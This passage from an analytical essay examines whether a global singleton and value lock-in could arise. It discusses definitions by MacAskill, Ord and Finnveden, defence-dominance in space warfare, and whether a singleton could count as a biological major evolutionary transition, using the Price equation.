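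- MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which is also the title of his Forethought essay. He means effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

Suppose an immortal ruler controls the whole world and has banned every religion but one. The ruler could lift the ban tomorrow but never will, and everyone who knows the ruler well is sure of this.

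Ord's definition leaves it unclear whether the ban is locked in, because the ruler's subjects cannot change it but the ruler could with a signature. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition because it requires deciding whose options count, which is especially difficult if someone has created beings that dislike certain changes. For example, the ruler might design a new generation of citizens to love the ban and then let them vote on it every year, so that they could end it at any election but never would.

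The ban is clearly locked in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because many religious policies were possible before the ruler took power and only one is likely now. It is also locked in under Riedel's definition if the ruler is an AGI. MacAskill thinks a ruler who could change course but won't is one of the main things people mean by lock-in, which is partly why he rejects definitions based on whether escape is possible.

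The choice of definition affects what people would do to prevent a bad future. Someone using Ord's definition might check whether the law had an amendment procedure and be reassured to find one. Someone using the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* would ask how likely anyone was to use that procedure. The second question is more useful to believers in the banned religions, who gain nothing from a power that the ruler never uses. It is also harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues imagine the probabilities as those of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and no such observer exists.

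They admit that their definition has a drawback. Two societies could both be almost certain never to bring back slavery. In one, machines punish anyone who discusses it. In the other, people have debated it for thousands of years and would still listen to a new argument. Both count as locked in under the definition, although only the first prevents people from reconsidering. A society's ability to change is therefore worth assessing separately from whether it is locked in.

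MacAskill calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, but says it has no sharp boundary. If the chance that democracy will last rises from 50% to 90%, people may disagree about whether the change is large enough to count as lock-in. He therefore treats lock-in as a large amount of path-dependence. In Forethought's *Better Futures* series, he adds that the word "lock-in" has confused readers and may lead people to underestimate how much they can achieve through smaller changes.

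The broader definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* can help show whether a singleton and lock-in can exist without each other, but Riedel's cannot, because it makes a singleton part of lock-in.

### A singleton without lock-in

If the citizens of a world republic could amend any law, including the constitution, their future might be as hard to predict as ours. We could be more confident that the republic would have no rivals, at least while it lasted, but its citizens' rights, beliefs and way of life could all still change.

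MacAskill accepts that even a world dictatorship might leave the future open, since the dictator could give up power or reflect at length and adopt better values. But he thinks dictatorship would make lock-in more likely, because many dictators want to entrench themselves and one person's decision might be enough to cause it. A dictator also never has to hear opposing views or justify moral opinions to critics, as people in an open debate do. MacAskill expects the results to be particularly bad because people who seek that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic.

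His argument is good evidence that a world dictatorship would be dangerous, but it also shows why a singleton and lock-in differ. When a dictator first takes over, the world may have a singleton whose long-run aims nobody can yet predict, and lock-in might follow within a year or never.

### Lock-in without a singleton

If groups left for space in different directions and could never coordinate again, the absence of a common authority would be locked in, but their laws and values might be very different and could keep changing.

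*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that some disasters, such as the spread of self-replicating machines, could destroy a civilisation that filled the galaxy. With enough independent groups, one of them would almost inevitably cause such a disaster. If a million settlements each had a one in a billion chance per year of causing one, the chance of a disaster within 1,000 years would be about 63%. An authority able to prevent this might have to exist before the first ships left, because one formed later could never catch up with them all.

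Competition could also lock in an outcome that nobody chose. Karnofsky describes a future in which advanced societies keep threatening one another, so the most aggressive and hardest-working beings come to fill most of the galaxy. The kind of life that prevailed would be easy to predict, even though particular societies would rise and fall unpredictably. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, Hanson says that one power might take over and impose its values, or competition without central control might select the values that spread best. He complains that MacAskill mixes up these two processes.

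### Defence-dominance

A world of many powers could also become stable because none of them could conquer another. This could happen under defence-dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Nuclear weapons are purely destructive, but MacAskill counts them as defence-dominant because even a much stronger country does not want to suffer a nuclear attack.

Suppose four powers have 60%, 22%, 12% and 6% of the world's military strength, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The strongest power cannot yet conquer the second, because that would take 66%. But it can conquer the third, add that power's 12% to its own, and then conquer the second with 72%. If an attacker instead needed 20 times the defender's strength, even the weakest power would be safe from the other three combined.

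Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks defence-dominance could last indefinitely if it still held once civilisation had invented every major technology, because no new weapon could then end it. AI might also strengthen defence-dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country could use AI to commit irrevocably to retaliating against attacks with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would also harm the country itself. An attacker could then no longer hope that the country's leaders would choose not to retaliate.

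#### Why space might favour defenders

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move resources across light-years, probably in full view. The defender could keep moving its resources at random, surround its system with dust that would be disastrous to hit at near light speed, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

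On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, and the attacker has three main options:

- A laser beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have aimed it using light that left the target five million years before the beam struck. It could hit stars, which move predictably, but not habitats that kept changing course.
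- A projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards its target. The defender might have more than 250,000 years to prepare, and would only need to push the projectile slightly off course.
- An invasion fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

Wiblin concludes that each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. This assumes the defender is prepared and widely dispersed. A civilisation that kept everything near a few stars could suffer terrible damage, and an attacker that valued destruction for its own sake might not care about the waste.

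The argument is also weaker over shorter distances. If the same projectile came from Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, the defender would have less than six months' warning. So defence-dominance is more plausible between galaxies than between neighbouring stars, where a singleton would first have to deal with independent settlements. Defence-dominance could help a singleton survive an encounter with aliens, but it would also protect any settlement that broke away.

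#### Frozen borders and open minds

If nobody could capture a star system, the first division of territory might last indefinitely. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would keep their power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could later sell or give away their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

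MacAskill does not think frozen borders would be enough for lock-in, because ideas could still spread. For example, the people of one star system might persuade those of another to abolish a cruel practice. Values would be locked in only if the powers also prevented such changes, perhaps by using AI to enforce their founders' laws.

The table gives an example of each combination, taking the values of the most powerful actors as the feature that may be locked in.

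| | Values locked in | Values not locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton** | An AI enforces one unchangeable constitution everywhere | The citizens of a world republic can amend any law |
| **No singleton** | Many powers hold territory that nobody can conquer, and each uses AI to enforce its founders' values | Rival states compete while their governments and beliefs keep changing, as they do today |

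A universal moral code that nobody could amend might belong in either of the "Values locked in" cells. Bostrom would count it as a singleton if it directed behaviour closely enough to coordinate all of world society in pursuit of goals. A narrower code could lock in some of people's values without creating a singleton.

### A singleton as the limiting case

A singleton matters for lock-in because it leaves only one independent actor who can change an outcome. Suppose a weapon stays out of use until some power decides to build it, and each power has an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given century. With ten powers, the chance that the weapon stays out of use that century is about 35%. With three it is 73%, and with one it is 90%. If that one power's aims rule out ever building the weapon, the chance is 100%.

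Having fewer actors can make change more likely, because a group of powers with vetoes can be more rigid than a single ruler. If three powers must all agree to amend a treaty, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance of an amendment is 0.1%. A single ruler with the same inclinations would have a 10% chance of making the change.

In a singleton, only one independent actor remains, and others, such as rebels or voters, can change things within its domain only if it lets them. *AGI and Lock-in* describes such an arrangement as stable against everything except certain people's decisions. If the actor's aims are also fixed, and do not themselves call for change, nobody can deliberately bring change about, which is the situation Riedel's definition describes. The singleton could still end through an accident, a design flaw or the arrival of aliens, so it would be permanent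 only if it could also survive those.

### Rulers, values and procedures

A fixed aim can leave a great deal open. An AI whose only aim was to carry out the results of fair elections would never change that aim, but its policies could change after every vote. It therefore helps to distinguish three things that a singleton might lock in:

- **Who rules.** MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, army and police with copies of himself. Stalin would stay in power, but the copies might change their views over the centuries.
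- **What the rulers value.** Rulers could die or retire while each successor pursued the same aims. People might also fix their own values, as a religious zealot would by choosing to become incapable of doubt.
- **How values may change.** A constitution could guarantee elections or free debate for ever without settling what people would decide.

MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of a particular person or regime. This seems right for most purposes. If a tyrant's successors always shared the tyrant's aims, their subjects would gain very little from a change of ruler.

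Locking in a procedure is the most attractive of the three, because it could stop anyone from locking in something worse. Hanson reports in his review that MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may need to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a secure period of perhaps many centuries in which people could debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

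Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect this debate could itself cause lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition. His objection is strongest if the protector is a singleton, because nobody else could stop it from favouring one side. The protector would have to be unable or unwilling to interfere, and people would have to be confident of this before giving it power.

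A permanent procedure could also fail to keep the future open without anyone breaking its rules. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. A world republic might guarantee every citizen a vote but let the ruling party design new citizens. Once the party had created enough loyal voters, it would win every election, and the fixed procedure would lock in the party's values. To prevent this, the constitution would also have to limit who could create voters and what preferences those voters could have.

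### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. For example, if the future is now equally likely to be excellent or worthless, the expected variance would fall by a third if events this century were equally likely to raise the chance of an excellent future to 79% or lower it to 21%. Those events would matter a great deal, even though most of the uncertainty would remain.

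He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Those other causes would therefore remove more than a sixth of the total variance. He lists six developments that could have such lasting effects:

- institutions that AGI enforces
- a global concentration of power
- widespread settlement of space
- the first immortal beings
- the widespread design of new beings
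- the ability of people to modify their own values

When MacAskill wrote the essay in August 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that many of these developments could arrive within years or decades of one another. He also thinks one country or alliance would probably become far stronger than the rest and try to protect its position, which might be the start of lock-in escape velocity.

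MacAskill's figure of a third is a rough personal judgement, since he offers no calculation for it. It is also not an estimate of how likely a singleton is, because only the concentration of power would by itself bring the world closer to one, and the settlement of space could make one permanently impossible.

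## Is a singleton the next major evolutionary transition?

Bostrom expects a singleton partly because people have come to live in larger and larger political units. He lists hunter-gatherer bands, chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, followed by today's multinational organisations, regional alliances and international bodies. Biologists have described similar steps in the history of life, such as single cells combining into animals. If a singleton would be another such step, the forces behind the earlier ones might also help produce it.

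The date of a world state is hard to predict from the political trend alone. If the number of independent communities has fallen by the same percentage every year since 1000 BC, Carneiro's estimates imply that it halved about every 260 years. At that rate it would reach one in about the year 4000, which is also the date Taagepera originally gave for a world state. But the number has risen since 1945, as decolonisation and the break-up of federations such as the Soviet Union created new states. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193.

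The last items on Bostrom's list also differ from the earlier ones. A chiefdom or a nation state governs its members, whereas most international bodies depend on governments for money and enforcement. These bodies may be a way for states to work together rather than the next larger unit.

### What counts as a transition?

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that a few major transitions had shaped the history of life. In many of them, units that used to reproduce separately could then reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined to form genomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Other transitions on their list, such as the origin of language, changed how information passes from one generation to the next.

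In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual on which selection acts. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give two tests for such a transition. The members must depend on one another so much that they can no longer reproduce outside the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism.

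Multicellular life passes both tests. A single-celled alga feeds, moves and divides by itself. In some species the daughter cells stay together after dividing, which may protect them from predators. Cells in the group can then specialise. In some algae, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their tails to keep the colony afloat. In animals, cells are so specialised that a skin cell cannot live alone.

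A skin cell leaves no long-term descendants, so it may seem odd that evolution produced cells like it. Hamilton's rule explains why. Selection favours helping a relative when

*rB* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the relative's reproduction, *C* is the loss to the helper's own, and *r* measures how closely related they are. The cells of an animal normally descend from one fertilised egg, so *r* is 1, and a cell's genes spread whenever its help does more good than harm. If *r* were only 0.25, the benefit would have to be more than four times the loss.

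Even when members of a group benefit from helping, their interests may conflict over how much each should help. Slime mould cells, for example, can live separately for many generations and gather into one body only in harsh conditions. Cells from different lineages may join the same body, and some cheat by leaving others to do the work. West and colleagues find that cells became permanently dependent on one another only in groups where daughter cells stayed together.

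A group can also pass one test and fail the other. *Melipona* bees cannot reproduce without their colony, but 5–14% of them compete to become queens, which wastes much of their labour. Human societies fail both tests, according to West and colleagues.

### Are human societies becoming individuals?

The ecologist Yohay Carmel thinks a human transition may nevertheless be under way. In *Human societal development* (2023), he looked for three changes that accompanied earlier transitions: larger groups, more specialisation and less ability to survive outside the group. The table gives some of his estimates for the first two.

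| Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer band | 25–40 | 2–4 |
| Uruk, a Mesopotamian city-state, over 5,000 years ago | About 40,000 in the city | More than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt | 0.9 million when first unified | More than 60 by about 3,900 years ago |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Largest states today | More than 1 billion | Thousands |

Carmel asks whether a small group could leave its society and survive in complete isolation. A few foragers sometimes could, because most of them had most of the skills they needed. A few weavers and clerks from Uruk would have been much less likely to survive. Carmel therefore thinks people became almost inseparable from their societies when cities appeared. He calls the transition "embryonic" because states still grow and collapse quickly.

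Carmel also suggests that the largest society today may be a global network of nearly eight billion people, fewer than the number of cells in most multicellular organisms. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, summarises this as a tentative sixth transition, after farming settlements, small cities, city-states, kingdoms and empires. Such a network would include the same people as a worldwide singleton. But none of Carmel's three measures shows whether anyone can make decisions for the whole network. A world market could be huge, specialised and impossible to leave, but have no agency at the top.

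Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood proposed another version of the hypothesis in 2021. They argue that people increasingly adapt through culture rather than genes, and that much of this culture belongs to groups. For example, no individual can build an irrigation system alone. Groups with useful practices grow, and the extra people help them develop more such practices. If this continued for thousands or millions of years, it could produce "cultural superorganisms" whose members cooperated completely. But this process requires competition between groups, so it would not obviously lead to a single group.

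#### McShea's four reasons for doubt

The biologist Daniel McShea compares human societies with the transitions that biologists already accept. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, points to these differences:

- **Human groups overlap.** A cell belongs to one body, but a person may belong to a family, a profession and a religion that all cross national borders. This makes it hard to say where one society ends and another begins.
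- **Societies rarely reproduce.** They mostly grow or persist, and McShea thinks that selection among things that only grow or persist is too slow to produce complex adaptations.
- **Human specialisation is reversible.** A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, but a firefighter can become a pianist.
- **People have not lost many parts.** The bacteria that became mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, lost many of their genes, and some worker insects have no ovaries. Human bodies have lost nothing comparable.

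McShea calls much of this evidence impressionistic, and he accepts that human societies might become individuals by some other route. The first reason is also weaker for a world society than for a nation, because trade and friendships across national borders would all be inside a society that included everyone.

The second reason is much stronger for a world society. Nejad Kourki considers the lack of reproduction a decisive objection to the whole idea. When organisms reproduce, selection can act on many variants at once and preserve the successful ones. A state that conquers its neighbour grows but does not reproduce. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a similar point about groups that gain members, noting that a large tree is not fitter just because it has more cells.

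The number of societies is also small. In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) estimate that there are about 200 nations, which typically last about 250 years. Selection could therefore act on only about 800 national lifetimes in a thousand years. By comparison, the world has an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, so the same period would include at least 15 billion company lifetimes.

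Some researchers try to avoid the problem by treating something else as the individual. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod look at groups of cultural traditions, such as the skills and customs needed to hunt large animals. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call the field "still largely speculative" in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to a collection that includes several of these proposals.

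A singleton has a further problem with reproduction. By definition, it has no independent rival within reach, so any society it founded would have to either remain under its authority as part of the same singleton or be too far away to compete with it. A singleton could therefore never belong to a population of competing parents and offspring like the one that produced animals.

### What can selection do with only one group?

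An equation that the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s shows what is missing. It can separate selection between groups from selection within them. Suppose that people live in groups of equal size, and that each person's successors, such as children or pupils, behave as that person did. Some people cooperate and others do not. Then

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)]

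On the left, Δ*z̄* is the change in the share of people who cooperate, and *w̄* is the average number of successors per person. On the right, *W* is a group's average number of successors per member, and *Z* is its share of cooperators. The covariance, Cov(*W*, *Z*), is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators tend to leave more successors per member.

The last term compares the people within each group in the same way. Here *w* is one person's number of successors, *z* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and E means the average over all groups. This term is negative if cooperators leave fewer successors than other members of their group.

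Suppose everyone benefits from having cooperative neighbours. In a group where a share *p* of the members cooperate, each non-cooperator leaves 1 + 2*p* successors, and each cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer because they spend time and resources helping others.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Successors per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
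| Successors per other member | 2.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 168 of 220 (76%) | 18 of 130 (14%) | 186 of 350 (53%) |

Cooperation becomes less common in both groups but more common overall, because the more cooperative group grows faster. In the equation, the between-group term is 0.135 and the within-group term is −0.08. They add up to 0.055, and dividing by the average of 1.75 successors gives a rise in cooperation of about 3 percentage points.

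If all 200 people are instead in one group and half of them cooperate, cooperators leave 1.5 successors each and the others leave 2. The share of cooperators falls from 50% to 43%. The between-group term is zero whatever numbers we choose, because a single group cannot differ from the average of all groups.

Cooperation could persist in a singleton. If the singleton rewarded cooperators or punished everyone else, the within-group term could become positive. But selection could not produce those rewards and punishments by replacing worse singletons with better ones. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, notes the same difficulty for the Earth's biosphere, which natural selection cannot act on as a whole because there is only one.

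### The population structure problem

Waring and colleagues argue that this difficulty already affects global problems such as climate change. Competition between groups often builds cooperation inside them. Rival gangs of lobster fishers in Maine, for example, seem to have become more cooperative internally because they fought over territory. The same process could produce rules for managing a whole planet only if many planet-sized societies competed, and Earth has room for only one. Waring and colleagues call this the "population structure problem".

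Competition among existing smaller groups may also make global cooperation harder. A country that burns more fossil fuel can gain wealth and power while everyone shares the damage. If countries start to fight over scarce resources, selection may favour the most aggressive countries and more destructive weapons. Waring and colleagues consider this path dangerous but say there is too little evidence to judge how likely it is.

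One country might win such a contest and create a singleton by conquest. Competition between groups would have helped to produce the singleton, but it would end when the last rival was defeated. The winner's institutions would have developed in a world of enemies and might be better suited to winning wars than to governing everyone. If fear of outsiders had held the country together, its members might also cooperate less once there were no outsiders left. This would add to the institutional decay that Hanson fears.

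The argument is weaker as a claim that nobody can build global institutions. Waring and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol, which governments negotiated even though rival versions could not be tested on other planets. They also point out that solving climate change would take much less cooperation than a full transition, because people would have to agree on which energy sources to use but would not have to give up reproducing independently.

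### Could anything replace competition between groups?

#### Deliberate design

Unlike cells, people can plan. Doolittle (2020), in *Evolutions' next major transition*, wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic that humanity might respond to global threats by starting to act as a single species. He considered this a possible major transition, unusual because conscious beings could direct it. Waring and colleagues also rely on foresight and planning, and suggest using peaceful competition, such as markets and contests for research grants, to find ways for groups to cooperate.

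Planners can reject a bad constitution without waiting for a society to adopt it and collapse, which is a strong reply to the claim that only selection could produce a workable world order. But they would have no earlier singleton to learn from. They could test a tax or a voting rule in one province, but that would not show them how a government behaves without outside rivals.

#### Selection for persistence

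Another reply is that selection does not always need reproduction. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025), the biologist Ford Doolittle tries to reconcile natural selection with the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings regulate conditions on Earth. He proposes that differences in how long things last could count as selection too. A clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) cannot reproduce, but it can outlast other clades. Everything alive today belongs to one clade. Doolittle accepts that its common ancestor must have had rivals, at least at first, but none of them has surviving descendants.

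This kind of selection can do much less than ordinary selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls it "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", according to *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* adds that, without replication, selection may be limited to sorting the variants that existed at the start, so their variety can only shrink.

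Suppose 100 distant planets each had a singleton, and ten survived for a million years. Those ten would probably have sturdier institutions than the original 100 had on average, but the failure of the other 90 would not have made any of the ten sturdier. A single planet would have only one singleton, which would either last or fail, so there would be no group from which the sturdier ones could survive.

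A singleton contains laws, offices and customs, and the ones that last longest may accumulate. But a custom can last because it serves the people who enforce it, even if it weakens the whole order. Waring and colleagues doubt that selection for persistence at the global scale could overcome the much faster selection among smaller groups. A singleton could restrain those groups, but only if it already had effective controls.

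#### Trial and error over time

Lenton describes a process called "sequential selection" that can work with only one system. An unstable arrangement soon breaks down, and the system keeps changing until it reaches a stable one. If something survives each breakdown, such as species or nutrient cycles, later arrangements tend to be more stable. In computer models of evolving ecosystems, the system often becomes more diverse and goes longer between upheavals.

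World politics might work in a similar way. After the League of Nations failed, governments kept some of its ideas when they designed the United Nations. But if a singleton failed, it would be interrupted or ended, so this process better explains how people might eventually reach a lasting world order than how the first singleton could be permanent. A catastrophe might also destroy the records and institutions that people would need to learn from it. And the process favours whatever lasts, which could be a dictatorship.

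### How a singleton could control selection

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom considers what a singleton could do about selection among its own members, rather than whether selection could produce a singleton. He fears that such selection could gradually eliminate everything we care about.

In his view, past progress is little comfort because some of it may have been luck. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved. Observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and they would all look back on a history of success, as we do. Even if past progress was not luck, it might not continue.

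Bostrom's remedy is a global policy that changes the "fitness function" of future beings, meaning how their traits affect the number of successors they leave. In the single group of 200 people, cooperators left 1.5 successors each and everyone else left 2. If the singleton taxed the others heavily enough that they left only 1.4 each, cooperators would rise from 50% to 52% of the population in one generation, even though the between-group term would still be zero.

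A singleton's lack of rivals, which prevents selection from improving it, would also be an advantage because competition could not undo its policies. If it imposed a tax, there would be no untaxed group to outgrow the taxed one.

Organisms and insect colonies restrain their members too. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs so thoroughly that a worker gains almost nothing by laying. In animals, a line of cells that escapes the body's controls can become a cancer. Most cancers die with the body, but Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes some that spread between animals, including dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These cancers have outlived the animals they came from and now evolve separately. A faction that escaped from a singleton with its own weapons and factories could likewise become an independent rival.

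However, West and colleagues think policing played only a limited part in the transitions to multicellular life and insect colonies. Conflict was usually low because of how the groups formed, for example from a single cell. Shulman's superorganisms would be similar, since their members would be copies of one mind. A world government of ordinary people would have to manage far more disagreement and would depend much more on laws and enforcement.

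### How far does the comparison go?

A singleton and an organism can both restrain competition among their members, but either a singleton or a transition in individuality could occur without the other. A dictator with an invincible army might rule thousands of villages that grew their own food and hardly traded. This would be a singleton, but the villagers could live and reproduce without it, and they might hate one another. Conversely, ten groups of people might each become as closely integrated as an ant colony and then compete for the Earth. All ten would have gone through a transition, but the world would have no singleton.

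An AI singleton would also probably not count as a new individual in the biological sense. Rainey considers a powerful AI that coordinates human affairs and is regularly updated but never reproduces. It could influence human evolution by changing which people did well, much as a new environment would, but only people would reproduce. He thinks a new kind of individual could emerge if children inherited AI systems shaped by their parents' use, because selection could then act on the combination of person and AI. But this would produce billions of separate combinations, with no single authority over them.

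A singleton would not be the next transition in individuality as biologists define it, because there would be no population of similar individuals for selection to act on. It could still be a major transition in a looser sense, which Nejad Kourki thinks may be useful for studying societies. But calling it one would not make it more likely. Earlier transitions happened because better-organised groups left more descendants than their rivals, and that process cannot occur among singletons on one planet.

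Nejad Kourki also worries that people who see a loss of freedom as a natural result of social evolution may stop resisting it. Carmel predicts that societies will exert more control over their members as the supposed transition continues. But Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine managed without much control from above.

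The comparison is most useful as a warning about a singleton's first defences against internal rebellion. Animals have effective defences against cancerous cells because animals with worse defences left fewer offspring. When those defences fail, one animal dies and the species continues. A singleton would have no ancestors to inherit defences from, and if its own failed, no other singleton could replace it.
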